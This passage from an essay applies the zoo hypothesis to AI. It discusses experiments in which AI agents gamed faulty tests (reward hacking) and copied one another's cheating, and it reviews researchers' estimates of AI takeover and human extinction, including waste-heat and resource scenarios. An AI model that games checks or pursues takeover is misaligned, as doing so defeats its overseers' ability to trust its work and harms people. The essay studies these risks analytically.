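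But the argument assumes that both AIs would agree to merge, although each would risk losing its own goals. Merging also does nothing to make the resulting AI friendly. If the merged AI did not want to leave humans alone, no part of it would object, whereas at least one of several separate AIs might take our side.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested how copies of the same language model behave in groups of 24. They paired copies at random and gave both a point if they picked the same letter from a list of ten. No copy was told that it belonged to a group, and each had access to only its last five encounters. Even so, the whole group came to pick the same letter, within about 15 rounds for all but the oldest of the four models.

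So copies can settle on a common rule with nobody in charge. But this rule was very easy to agree on, because it made no difference which letter won and no agent gained by holding out. It could also be overturned by adding enough agents that always used a different letter, which led the rest of the group to switch to that letter.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used opinions instead of letters. In groups of 50 copies of a model, they picked one copy at a time, showed it which of two opinions each of the others supported, and asked which it wanted to support. The answer depended on the model's own leaning and a pull towards the majority. If the pull was strong and the leaning weak, a group that began with most members supporting one opinion kept supporting it, even though every member leaned towards the other.

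The outcome varied a good deal across the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, and some groups always returned to their own leaning. But in the most fragile cases, adding stubborn agents numbering less than a tenth of the group was enough to change the group's opinion, and the change lasted after those agents had gone.

These are small experiments on simple choices, with models that are no longer the best, but they show that we can't predict what thousands of copies will do together from what one does alone. They also suggest that if copies of one AI gave up on restraint, they might all do it at about the same time. That risk would be smaller in a galaxy of separate civilizations.

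### When one agent breaks the rule

Rival companies train their own models, so not all AIs are copies of one another. These models behave differently, and one company's model may see another's break a rule that both are supposed to follow.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), published in November, reports 17 experiments in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) received programming problems. One of the tests for each problem was faulty, and every correct program failed it. The agents were told not to use tricks to get past the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task as specified. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote a program that just returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

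For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same OpenAI model. Each agent could see the latest work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest work. On the first problem, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where the honest agents kept quiet, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

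Astronomers worry about a defector who ruins the zoo directly, by contacting us. Vaid's defector instead led others to defect. If restraint towards humans broke down in the same way, AIs that would otherwise have kept to the rule might give it up after seeing another AI get away with breaking it.

The spread was far from universal. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In smaller experiments with several models, agents saw a teammate's cheat pass an automatic check. The OpenAI models then became much more likely to cheat, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times. This may not be a lasting difference between the companies, since Vaid mentions another team's finding that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

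The choice to cheat on a programming test resembles the choice to interfere with humans in one way. An agent that obeyed the rule had to accept failing the test, and an AI that left humans alone would often have to give up something it could use. In both cases, an agent that sees someone else avoid the loss may be tempted to do the same.

But nobody gets hurt when a program passes a faulty test, and a model might be much less likely to break a rule against harming people. Besides setting a bad example, the cheat gave the other agents a working method, which they may have lacked. All the tasks were also of one kind. The experiments are good evidence that contact among AIs can spread rule-breaking as well as rules, but weak evidence about whether AIs would join in harming humans.

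They also offer some hope that AIs could hold each other to a rule. In one of the smaller experiments, a single cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. Only 12 did when one honest agent posted a warning, and only 2 did after two warnings. Warnings did much less once the automatic check had accepted the cheat. In another experiment where this happened, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. To police one another's treatment of humans, AIs would probably need to object to the first breach before the rest came to see it as allowed.

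## Sharing one planet: what it would cost AI to leave humans alone

Ball thought that advanced aliens would probably do us little harm. He wrote in 1985 that contact often destroys the weaker of two cultures, but only when the two are close enough in age to exchange ideas, and there may be no other civilization in the Galaxy that close to ours. He noted an exception from biology, where species can destroy one another when they "directly compete for the same resources". Aliens with no use for an Earthlike planet wouldn't be competing with us, but an AI that already runs on Earth might be.

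Biologists call this competitive exclusion. In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgy Gause kept two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond creature, in the same tubes and gave them the same food. One species died out without ever being attacked, because the other ate more of the food. Gause then put the losing species in with a third that fed mostly at the bottom of the tube, and both survived. The transfer argument depends on something like the second result, because an AI would give up very little by leaving humans alone if the two needed different resources.

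### What AI and humans both use

AI runs on electricity, and the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of it in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA). That is about 1.7% of the 28,600 terawatt-hours the world used that year, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. The IEA expects data centres to use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026) of its latest World Energy Outlook, as Euronews reported in *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). AI accounts for only part of these data centre totals, but its part is growing fastest. Electricity use by data centres built for AI rose 50% in 2025.

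So far the competition is mild. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use about 800 gigawatts, nearly fifteen times as much as all the data centres. The IEA notes that communities are pushing back against new data centres and worrying about their electricity bills. But people settle these local disputes through planning rules and prices, which companies have to respect and a misaligned superintelligence might not.

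If an AI didn't leave humans alone, farmland would be an obvious thing to take. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Ordinary solar panels covering that much land would produce about 70 kilowatts on average, or 700 times the power a human body uses. Growing food there would look like a great waste of sunlight to an AI that could use the electricity but had no use for the person.

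### Seventy-seven dollars

Some people reply that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would not need the little that humans use. This view is common among effective accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. Yudkowsky argues against it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024).

He imagines a superintelligence building a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors that surrounds the Sun and catches all its light. The Earth would freeze unless the builder left a gap for it. To find the size of the gap, picture sunlight spreading out over a sphere whose radius is the Earth's distance from the Sun, d. The area of that sphere is 4πd². The Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR², so its share of the sunlight is

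πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)²

R is about 6,400 kilometres and d about 150 million, which gives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion.

The same fraction of $170 billion, the fortune of the French luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, is about $77. Arnault would never miss $77, but Yudkowsky argues that he won't send it to you for that reason alone. He could easily do so, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on the size of his fortune. If he kept spending $77 on one thing after another, he would run out of money after about two billion things, and there are far more things than that to spend money on.

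The gap in the Dyson sphere matters only if somebody builds the sphere, and a superintelligence might be content with much less. Yudkowsky doubts that this would last, because a company whose AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody would call it a failure and build another. An AI that wanted to minimize its own effort might also build a more active AI to do its work. Earth would keep its sunlight this way only if every AI able to build the collectors were content with little, or if something stopped the ones that weren't. The zoo hypothesis similarly requires every civilization able to reach us to want to leave us alone.

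Perhaps humans could trade with AI for the sunlight they need. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make ten sausages and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes 30 sausages and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 Sylvanian sausages, both countries eat as much as before, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

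Ricardo's law shows that two countries do better by trading than by working separately, but one of them might do better still by taking the other's land. The law also assumes that the Sylvanians will still be there however low their wages fall. Horses could still pull things after the car arrived, but their work was no longer worth the price of their hay. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. If machines could do our work cheaply, a person's wages might likewise fall below the rent on the 0.2 hectares needed to feed them. People who owned the land could live on the rent instead, but only as long as they could make the AI respect their ownership.

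### A billionth or a trillionth

Yudkowsky's argument shows that an AI that doesn't care about us at all won't spare us just because doing so would take few of its resources. An AI that cares slightly could still spare us for that reason, and the best-known exchange about this took place under a post by Soares.

Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) considers an AI that is completely indifferent to humans. Such an AI might freeze the Earth by enclosing the Sun, and might burn the plants and animals for fuel. Soares recalls that a square metre of the living world holds about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. The Sun holds far more energy, but an indifferent AI could use both, and it would burn the biosphere too if that yielded more energy than collecting it used.

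That is correct, but the gain is extremely small. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning all of them would release about 2 × 10²² joules. The Sun gives off that much energy in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI do what people intend, replied in the comments that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on protecting the environment, being kind to fictional characters and showing respect to gods they don't believe in. So even a very slight preference for humans being alive or dead would matter more to an AI than the resources. Christiano knew of no convincing account of AI psychology that would let anyone be confident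 an AI wouldn't care even that much about the civilization that made it. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, while the post had made it sound more like 99%.

Soares answered that he had only been explaining what an indifferent AI would do. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like humans. But he expected such an AI to redesign us to suit its taste, much as people who preserved a wilderness might also remove the suffering of its animals. He counted being replaced by an improved copy as being killed.

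Soares also thought it plausible that an AI would keep records of our brains to sell to aliens, and he didn't rule out a small future for humanity in an alien zoo. A reader asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI to want such a zoo, then suggested that there would be many aliens and only some would have to care. One interested buyer would be enough to make us worth keeping, whereas Ball's zoo requires that no one defect.

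### What different kinds of survival cost

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), prices several kinds of survival separately, as fractions of everything that AI could eventually obtain:

| What the AI keeps | Greenblatt's rough price | What humans would get |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth, without catastrophic damage | Probably under a billionth | Possibly non-interference |
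| Living human bodies, perhaps in a shelter on a ruined planet | Less than that | Preservation |
| Human minds copied into computers | Perhaps a trillionth | Preservation at most |

The right-hand column applies the terms introduced earlier and isn't Greenblatt's. Greenblatt counts it as killing to copy people into computers against their will, unless they would accept it on reflection.

The ways of keeping humans alive that take fewer resources are also worse for us. An AI with only a very slight wish to keep humans alive might satisfy it by putting us in a shelter while it boiled the oceans. Only an AI that cared about how we live would have reason to leave us the whole planet. The fact that sparing us would take few resources is therefore a better argument that AI would keep us alive than that it would leave us undisturbed, as Ball's aliens do.

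Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree much less about the resources an AI would need to spare humans than about what the AI would be like. Yudkowsky observed that an AI that wanted to keep every human body running could do so with 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Both think an AI could easily spare the resources, but would do so only if it cared about us at all. Whether its training would make it care depends on how we build AI, not on the size of the solar system.

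Greenblatt gives rough estimates of what would happen if misaligned AI took over. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep us alive, either because it cared or because someone else would reward it. He puts the chance that such a small motive wouldn't be enough at around 20%. After some adjustments, he estimates a 25% chance that the AI's industrial growth would kill a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone. Once he adds deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want people dead, he expects about half of all living people to die and puts the chance of extinction at 25%.

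One reader who accepted Greenblatt's reasoning put the chance that AI would care even a little about humans at no more than 10 or 15%. Most of that came from the possibility of trade with aliens, and only about 1% from preferences the AI picked up in training. Lowering the chance from 85% to 15% changes the likely outcome from survival to death, even though sparing humans would take the same resources.

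### The cost of waiting

An AI that left the Earth's sunlight to humans would lose it permanently, but the loss would be tiny for an AI that could spread to other stars. The Galaxy contains at least 100 billion stars, so even leaving us the whole Sun would mean giving up at most a hundred-billionth of them. Greenblatt thinks the main sacrifice would come much earlier, when the AI's industry was still growing on Earth and had to expand more slowly to avoid killing people. He expects the delay to be under a month, and very probably under a year.

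An AI that cared only about its share of the distant future would lose very little by waiting a month. The universe is expanding, which carries distant galaxies out of reach. A spacecraft that left today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now about 16.5 billion light-years away. If it left a year later, it would fall about one light-year short. A sphere's volume is proportional to the cube of its radius, so the reachable volume would shrink by about three parts in 16.5 billion. A month's delay would therefore reduce it by roughly one part in 66 billion.

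Suppose instead that the AI were impatient and valued everything 5% less for each year it had to wait, as a human investor might. It would then lose about 0.4% of everything it hoped for by waiting a month. That is hundreds of millions of times more than in the previous calculation, and a slight fondness for humans would no longer outweigh the loss. Greenblatt points out that an AI like this would also have less reason to take over, because much of the reward would come too late to interest it, and that it would be more open to a deal.

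AIs might have to give up even more to leave humans alone if they were competing with each other. Suppose two equally strong AIs each double their number of factories every month. If one pauses for a month to protect the people living nearby, the other ends up twice as large, and the first AI's share of the total drops from a half to a third. It has lost a third of its position, compared with a billionth if the AIs had acted together. Christiano thought conflict between AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares didn't expect long struggles over resources, because he thought one AI could quickly gain a decisive lead.

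AIs on the same planet could at least discuss slowing down together, but any AI that slowed down would be gambling that the others would too.

An AI might also intend to look after us but never get round to it. Greenblatt notes that human organizations are bad at very small, very cheap tasks that have nothing to do with their main work. He thinks a superintelligence would probably manage better, but this risk is one of his reasons for doubting that a slight motive to look after us would always be enough.

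### Too hot for people

Christiano thought the by-products of fast industrial growth were much more likely to kill us than a Dyson sphere was. Heat is the easiest by-product to calculate, and clean technology can't eliminate it, because nearly all the energy a machine uses, including for computing, ends up as heat.

The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and sends the same amount back into space as infrared radiation. The power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. So if machines release a little extra heat, the planet warms until it is radiating that much more, and the warming is roughly

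ΔT ≈ (T/4) × (extra heat / absorbed sunlight)

Here T is 255 kelvin, the temperature the Earth appears to have from space, judging by its radiation. Extra heat equal to 1% of the absorbed sunlight is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, about 60 times as much as humans use now, and would warm the Earth by about 0.6 kelvin. Extra heat of 10% would warm it by about 6 kelvin, roughly as much as it has warmed since the coldest part of the last ice age. Neither figure includes feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground, so the real warming would probably be more than twice as large.

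Today's data centres would have to grow about 20,000-fold to release 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts. That would take a little over 70 years if they went on doubling every five years, as the IEA expects them to do until 2030, and less than 15 years if they doubled every year.

Solar panels on the ground would mostly avoid this problem, because the land would have absorbed most of the same sunlight anyway. But to produce 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, panels that convert a fifth of the light into electricity would have to cover an area about the size of Africa. Fusion plants would leave the land free, but they would heat the planet. Bringing power down from orbit would also heat it.

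An AI that cared about us could stay below 1% and still have a vast amount of energy. It could also cancel the heat with a sunshade in space, which would need to be at least the size of Peru to offset 1%. That seems feasible for a civilization that uses 60 times as much energy as ours. An indifferent AI would have no reason to do either until the heat impaired its machines, and by then the heat would have been killing people for some time.

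### What machines can survive

A person can't survive for long in humid air much above 35 °C, because sweat stops cooling the body. Computer chips routinely run at 70 °C. Machines also don't need food or breathable air, and they would rust more slowly without oxygen. The difference between what kills people and what damages machines is central to a story by the AI researcher Andrew Critch in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).

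The story begins with software that helps managers run their companies. It works so well that the managers hand their jobs over to it, and companies that refuse fall behind. The automated companies soon trade materials, construction and power mostly with one another, and no longer need any business that isn't automated. Their former workers get generous pensions. Goods are cheap, which makes it hard to argue in court that the companies are doing harm, and countries that regulate them strictly lose ground to countries that don't. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are not acting in humanity's interest, they are too well defended to stop, and people depend on them too heavily for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen become depleted, and humans die out.

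In Critch's story, humans die without anyone wanting to kill them, just as Gause's winning *Paramecium* displaced its competitor without hostility. Critch tells three versions. One automates engineers before managers, and another automates banks along with everyone else. All three end the same way, because the pressure to produce more doesn't depend on who responds to it first. This is a problem for the transfer argument even if each AI is mildly well disposed towards us, because no single company could save the water supply by using less, and it might go out of business if it tried.

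Oxygen seems the least likely of the three to run out by accident. The atmosphere contains so much that burning every living thing on Earth would use up only about 0.1% of it. Farmland and fresh water are much more vulnerable, since data centres already compete with people for both.

In the comments on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch has since given a 35% chance that we lose control of one of the first very capable AIs and die as a result, and a further 50% chance that we hand over the Earth gradually and then die from pollution, resource depletion or war, with the last humans gone between 2040 and 2050. One reader replied that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's wealth and political power, and that AI might help them see it coming and agree on what to do. Another thought that any AI able to run an economy without us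 would probably cause a quicker disaster first. The first reply is a good reason to doubt a figure as high as 50%. A shortage of water or farmland would take years to kill everyone, and people would notice long before the end, though in the story they notice and still can't stop it.

### Would AI go somewhere else?

An AI might prefer to live in space. In the right orbit, sunlight is about seven times as plentiful as the average on the ground, because there are no nights or clouds. Space is also uninhabited. The main drawback is again heat, which a computer in a vacuum can only shed by radiating it away. A one-gigawatt data centre would need about a square kilometre of radiators at room temperature, which is inconvenient but not much of a reason to stay on Earth.

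If AI moved away from Earth, distance would make it easier for AI to leave us alone, as it does for aliens. This is the best case for the transfer argument, and it fits Ball's comparison of an Earthlike planet to an empty eggshell. But a chick uses up what is inside the egg before it leaves the shell. Ball's aliens left theirs long ago, while AI would still need mines, factories and launch sites on Earth before it could go anywhere. Greenblatt expects that AI would have to give up the most to protect us during this period.

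An AI that moved off the Earth might also leave humans alone only for a while. The asteroids in the main belt would not supply much raw material, since together they weigh about 3% as much as the Moon. The Earth contains half of the matter in the four rocky planets. An AI would probably start with Mercury, which has weaker gravity and stronger sunlight, but if it kept building it would eventually have a reason to come back for the Earth. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity would take about as much energy as the Sun puts out in a week. An AI that enclosed the Sun would darken the Earth even if it never came back.

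If an AI moved into space, we would be safe from it for as long as it was busy elsewhere. We would be safe for good only if it stopped growing or decided to spare us. Any AIs that stayed on Earth would also have to be harmless.

### Keeping the Earth cool

The scientist James Lovelock had a more hopeful reason for thinking that machines would share the planet. His Gaia theory treats life and the Earth as a single system that keeps the planet habitable. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that electronic beings, which he called cyborgs, would soon surpass us. He wrote in an extract published by Nautilus that, "initially at least", they would need us and the rest of the living world to keep the Earth cool, so there would be no war between humans and machines.

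The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and over very long periods living things have helped to offset this by drawing carbon dioxide out of the air. In another extract, The MIT Press Reader's *Gaia's Fever*, Lovelock worried that an asteroid or a volcano could now damage the living world beyond recovery, and saw keeping the planet cool as a precaution. If machines depended on the same cooling system, they would have a selfish reason to look after it, even if they cared nothing for us.

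But the Sun brightens by only about 1% every 100 million years, while data centres that kept doubling every five years would add the same amount of heat within a century. Machines trying to keep the planet cool would do better to start with their own waste heat. A sunshade could offset that heat, but forests and plankton couldn't remove carbon dioxide nearly fast enough to do so. Lovelock himself expected the cyborgs to cool the planet in other ways too, according to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*. Each of those would make them less dependent on living things.

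Even if the machines did need the living world, they wouldn't need people. In an interview with Science Focus, James Lovelock said that humans contribute to the system more through their intelligence than through their metabolism, and intelligence is what a superintelligence would be least likely to want from us. Lovelock thought the cyborgs might keep some of us anyway and "exhibit collections of live humans", much as people go to Kew Gardens to look at the plants.

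## Shared origin and constant contact

The humans in Lovelock's collections would presumably know that they had keepers, but Ball's keepers stay hidden, which needs more explanation than their leaving us alone. Kuiper and Morris offered one in *Searching for Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (1977). They thought that nuclear fusion could drive a ship at a tenth of the speed of light, so the Galaxy should by now be either almost empty of technological civilizations or thoroughly colonized. If it is colonized, we need to explain why we haven't heard from the colonizers.

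Their reason, in a passage that Ball quotes, was that full access to a superior civilization's knowledge would "abort" our further development if it came before we had reached a certain stage. We would absorb what that civilization knew and add nothing to it.

This gives aliens two motives for hiding. They might do it for our sake, because our lives are better if we find things out for ourselves. Or they might do it for their own sake, because a civilization that works alone may discover something the aliens missed, and will stop looking once they give it the answers. Ball thought that avoiding contact was probably good for both sides.

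### The perpetual pupil

Ball felt strongly about the first of these motives. "Being a perpetual pupil is not to my liking," he wrote. He would rather do research, by which he meant discovering something that nobody else knows.

By that definition, hiding doesn't protect research. If the Galaxy is full of civilizations that already know almost everything, Newton only rediscovered what they knew, whether or not they tell us. Hiding protects our belief that we made these discoveries first. It also protects our habit of working things out for ourselves, which seems more worth protecting.

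An AI can't hide from people who built it and talk to it every day. Even if it fell silent later, we would still know about it. Since contact has already happened, non-interference can only mean limiting the AI's influence. For example, an AI might give a student a hint instead of a proof, or explain the arguments about a new tax without trying to persuade anyone.

Limits like these are harder to keep than silence. Whoever decides what to withhold from us is also steering our development, and withholding can be cruel. Hidden aliens who knew how to cure cancer would be letting nearly ten million people a year die of it. We couldn't resent them, because we wouldn't know they existed, but we would resent an AI that did the same.

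It also wouldn't be enough for the AI to let us choose whether to look at its answers. Plenty of people enjoy a crossword with the solution printed at the back of the book because they can choose not to look. But if a researcher chooses not to look, somebody else will, and will publish first.

### What young mathematicians report

Mathematics offers an early test of Kuiper and Morris's fear, because AI became good at mathematical research very quickly. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. While they were preparing the survey, news broke of an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. Of those who answered a question about staying in academic mathematics, 69.9% said they had become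 less likely to stay over the last couple of months.

*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) also reports that AI had left 77% of respondents less motivated to do research and 10% more motivated. If AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 respondents said they would be "very unhappy" and 6 said they would be "very happy".

The written comments come closer to what Kuiper and Morris had in mind. One respondent compared an AI's proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. They could cross it and trust every plank, but they had never touched the rock in the valley below and didn't know why the bridge had to be there. Another had begun asking AI to explain difficult papers and found it harder each time to go back to working through one alone. A third liked having a steady supply of suggestions but had missed some obvious observations that weren't among them. People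 who are given several ideas rarely look for more, so this is a small example of contact making a pupil less likely to find something new.

The 69.9% figure is weaker evidence because it mixes the loss of discovery with the loss of jobs. Someone who leaves mathematics because nobody will pay for it may still want to discover things. Romero reports that 76% expected AI to make it harder to get a tenure-track post, and one respondent pictured an administrator choosing between a postdoc and AI use at a twentieth of the price.

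The sample isn't reliable either. The survey spread through departmental mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, so it probably attracted people with strong feelings about AI. Brandenberger and colleagues warn that it isn't a rigorous study and that their own opinions may have affected it. It also recorded only how people felt about their plans, and nobody yet knows how many will leave. Almost all respondents replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI solutions to open problems, so their views may already be out of date.

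Not everyone was unhappy. Some got more done, and one was excited to understand the answers to questions AI had settled, but missed the struggle. Another would be content to learn from AI, having never cared much about being first: "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine."

### In defence of teachers

Most people have never discovered anything new to humanity, and they don't feel that their development was cut short. They learned nearly everything they know from somebody else and then decided what to do with it. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, but millions of people still play chess, often using a computer to train.

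Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect something similar in mathematics. They think AI will move mathematicians from an "ownership culture", which values being first to prove a theorem, towards understanding, judgement and explanation. There will be far more mathematics to explore, and people can still decide which parts are worth understanding. They also want the profession to respect those who would rather not use AI.

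Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI a fantastic tool for somebody at his career stage. He has used it to prove new theorems and to proofread midterm exams. But he asks what mathematicians will do to protect what needs protecting before it is gone for good. Established mathematicians have already spent years struggling with problems unaided, an experience the students in the survey worry they will miss.

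AI should also be easier to learn from than an alien would be, because its mathematics grew out of ours and it can explain a proof in English, using lemmas people already know. But this doesn't always help. One respondent's project had stalled for several weeks because it depended on an AI-written paper that none of its human authors could properly explain.

On balance, the survey suggests that early contact can discourage the people who most enjoy discovery, but it doesn't show that a whole civilization would stop developing. Kuiper and Morris imagined a civilization that had finished most of its research giving us its knowledge all at once. AI, however, is still making discoveries, and people can take part for as long as they have something to contribute.

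### Losing influence without a hostile act

Having a teacher is less worrying if people can still choose their own ends, but that assumes their choices will continue to count. Jan Kulveit and colleagues questioned this assumption in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they can't run without them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and newspapers need writers. If AI fills these roles instead, institutions will have less reason to do what people want.

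People would still have votes and money to spend, but they might achieve less and less with them. These losses of influence could reinforce each other. For instance, companies that no longer needed workers could spend more on influencing laws, while films and news made by AI changed what voters asked for. This could happen without anyone seizing power or any AI wishing us harm. Critch's story about automated companies describes much the same process in the economy, and Kulveit and colleagues extend it to politics and culture.

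Governments that live on oil revenue give some idea of how this might work. They don't depend on taxing their citizens, and many of them largely ignore those citizens. Norway is an exception, probably because it was a solid democracy before it found oil. So the outcome isn't inevitable and may depend on how good a country's institutions are before its government stops depending on its people. The argument describes a tendency, and nobody has measured how strong it would be.

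Constant contact between AIs and people creates a difficulty for applying the zoo hypothesis to AI. An alien civilization can avoid interfering with us just by keeping quiet, but a million AIs on Earth could each treat people considerately and still, together, change the whole course of human development.

The mathematicians describe a small version of this. One would strongly prefer never to use AI in mathematics, but felt pressure to because others were using it to work faster. This mathematician said they would strictly follow a rule that the whole field had agreed on, but no such rule exists. The zoo hypothesis requires every alien civilization to hold back, and here humans would have to hold back as well.

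An AI that cared about our development could still encourage people to try a problem before asking for the answer, and refuse to help anyone rig an election. But it couldn't leave us to find everything out for ourselves, which is what Ball wanted from the aliens.

### What AI has already learned from us

The aliens' other motive for hiding was what they might learn. Nielsen (2015), in *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, tries to imagine what that would be. If the Cuban Missile Crisis had ended in nuclear war, an alien who came later to find out why Earth's radio transmissions had stopped would find two dead probes circling the Sun. On the ground it would find a pattern of radioactive craters joined by the remains of roads, and could work out from this where the great cities had been. It would also see that humans had built large computers but had not yet learned to make them small.

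Nielsen then has the alien arrive about fifty years later in our own history, with no war. Two of our spacecraft have left the solar system and computers are everywhere, but nobody has been to the Moon for decades and supersonic airliners have come and gone. Many of the dangers of 1962 remain. By comparing the two visits, an observer could learn how a technological civilization changes and which problems it fails to solve.

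A patient observer could watch for much longer. Ten thousand years of human civilization would be 1% of the life of a million-year-old civilization. A century is the same fraction of ours, and some of our scientific projects have already lasted longer than that.

An AI built on Earth has a great advantage over Nielsen's alien. Its training data probably included descriptions of cities whose locations the alien would have to work out from craters. It can also read transcripts of President Kennedy's discussions with his advisers during the missile crisis. It therefore starts out knowing much of what the aliens could have learned only by hiding from us, so it gains correspondingly less by leaving us undisturbed.

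The records do have gaps. Most people who ever lived left no writing, and those who wrote seldom mentioned what everyone around them took for granted. They also couldn't describe what hasn't happened yet. Any scientific reason for an AI to keep humans alive has to come from gaps like these.

### What living humans could add

Most obviously, we could give AI more of what it already learns from. People keep writing books, starting religions and falling out with each other, and an AI could keep learning from that for as long as we lasted. But we are no longer an independent source. An AI that studies next year's student essays to learn about humans will find many that AI wrote. Humans who had never dealt with AI would be more informative, but an AI would have to raise some in isolation to get them, which would be an extreme form of interference.

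Contact does create something new to study, since there are no records of how a species copes with machines smarter than itself. That might interest an AI, but it would be a reason to stay and watch the effects of its own interference rather than a reason not to interfere.

Humans are also the only known case in which biology led to advanced technology. If an AI destroyed the evidence of how that happened, it couldn't recover it, and it might not know in advance which parts it would need. Museums kept peregrine falcon eggs for decades before anyone measured the shells and found that they had become thinner after farmers began using DDT. That is a good argument for keeping things whose use isn't yet clear. But the eggs were stored specimens, and an AI might likewise be satisfied with frozen tissue and a good archive rather than living humans.

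A more ambitious argument is that an AI could learn about aliens by studying us. Some people expect that a superintelligence with almost any goal, even one that only wanted to make gold atoms, would worry about meeting a dangerous civilization in space. It would study its own origins for clues to what other civilizations might be like, and human history is a large part of those origins. On this view, we might remain useful to it for billions of years.

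Sceptics reply that it isn't enough for us to be useful. Studying us would have to teach the AI more than it could learn by spending the same resources on something else, and there are several candidates:

- It could study other AIs, which would exist anyway and might resemble advanced aliens more closely than we do.
- It could study other animals, or design new ones to test a particular theory about how intelligence evolves.
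- It could simulate human history many times over, with variations, where the real one happened only once.
- It could raise a small number of humans and experiment on them.

Simulation isn't a perfect substitute for living people. A simulation built from our records would omit whatever the records omit, and the AI would have to check it against real people. Nobody can yet simulate a human brain in detail, while a living one runs on about 20 watts, so for now living people are more practical to study. An AI that could copy brains into computers wouldn't have that problem, but the people in its simulations might suffer, because a simulation meant to help it understand our history would have to include the famines.

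Checking a simulation also wouldn't take many people. The margin of error in a random sample of n people is roughly 1/√n, so 10,000 people give a margin of about one percentage point, and a million give a tenth of a point. Each extra person improves the estimate less than the one before, so an AI would probably stop adding people long before it reached eight billion.

On the other hand, Greenblatt's estimates suggest that keeping us alive would take few resources, so a fairly mild scientific interest might be enough for an AI to spare the whole Earth, and it would more easily be enough for it to keep a small captive population. Scientific interest is therefore a decent reason to expect an AI to preserve some humans, but a poor reason to expect it to leave all of us alone. The exception would be an AI that wanted to learn how humans behave without interference, and it is already too late to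 find that out.

### More interesting than rocks

Elon Musk is more hopeful about what an AI's curiosity would do for us. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a July interview with The Economist, he thought it unlikely that humans would still be in charge in ten years, which is why he relies on the AI's curiosity.

Musk gave his latest version of the claim in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, which aired in October. According to 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), a Chinese news report, Musk thought a superintelligence might have little interest in ruling us, much as people don't usually go into the forest to interfere with chimpanzees. He hoped AI would be truthful and curious, because a curious AI might prefer to see humanity keep developing and spread to other planets.

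Musk had explained his reasoning more fully in February, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe will want to know what becomes of humanity, and that wiping us out would be "much less interesting" to it than watching us "grow and prosper". Getting rid of us would let the AI build slightly more robots, all much alike, but it would lose the information we contain. Musk added that this was only probable, and that an AI might not stick to the mission its makers gave it.

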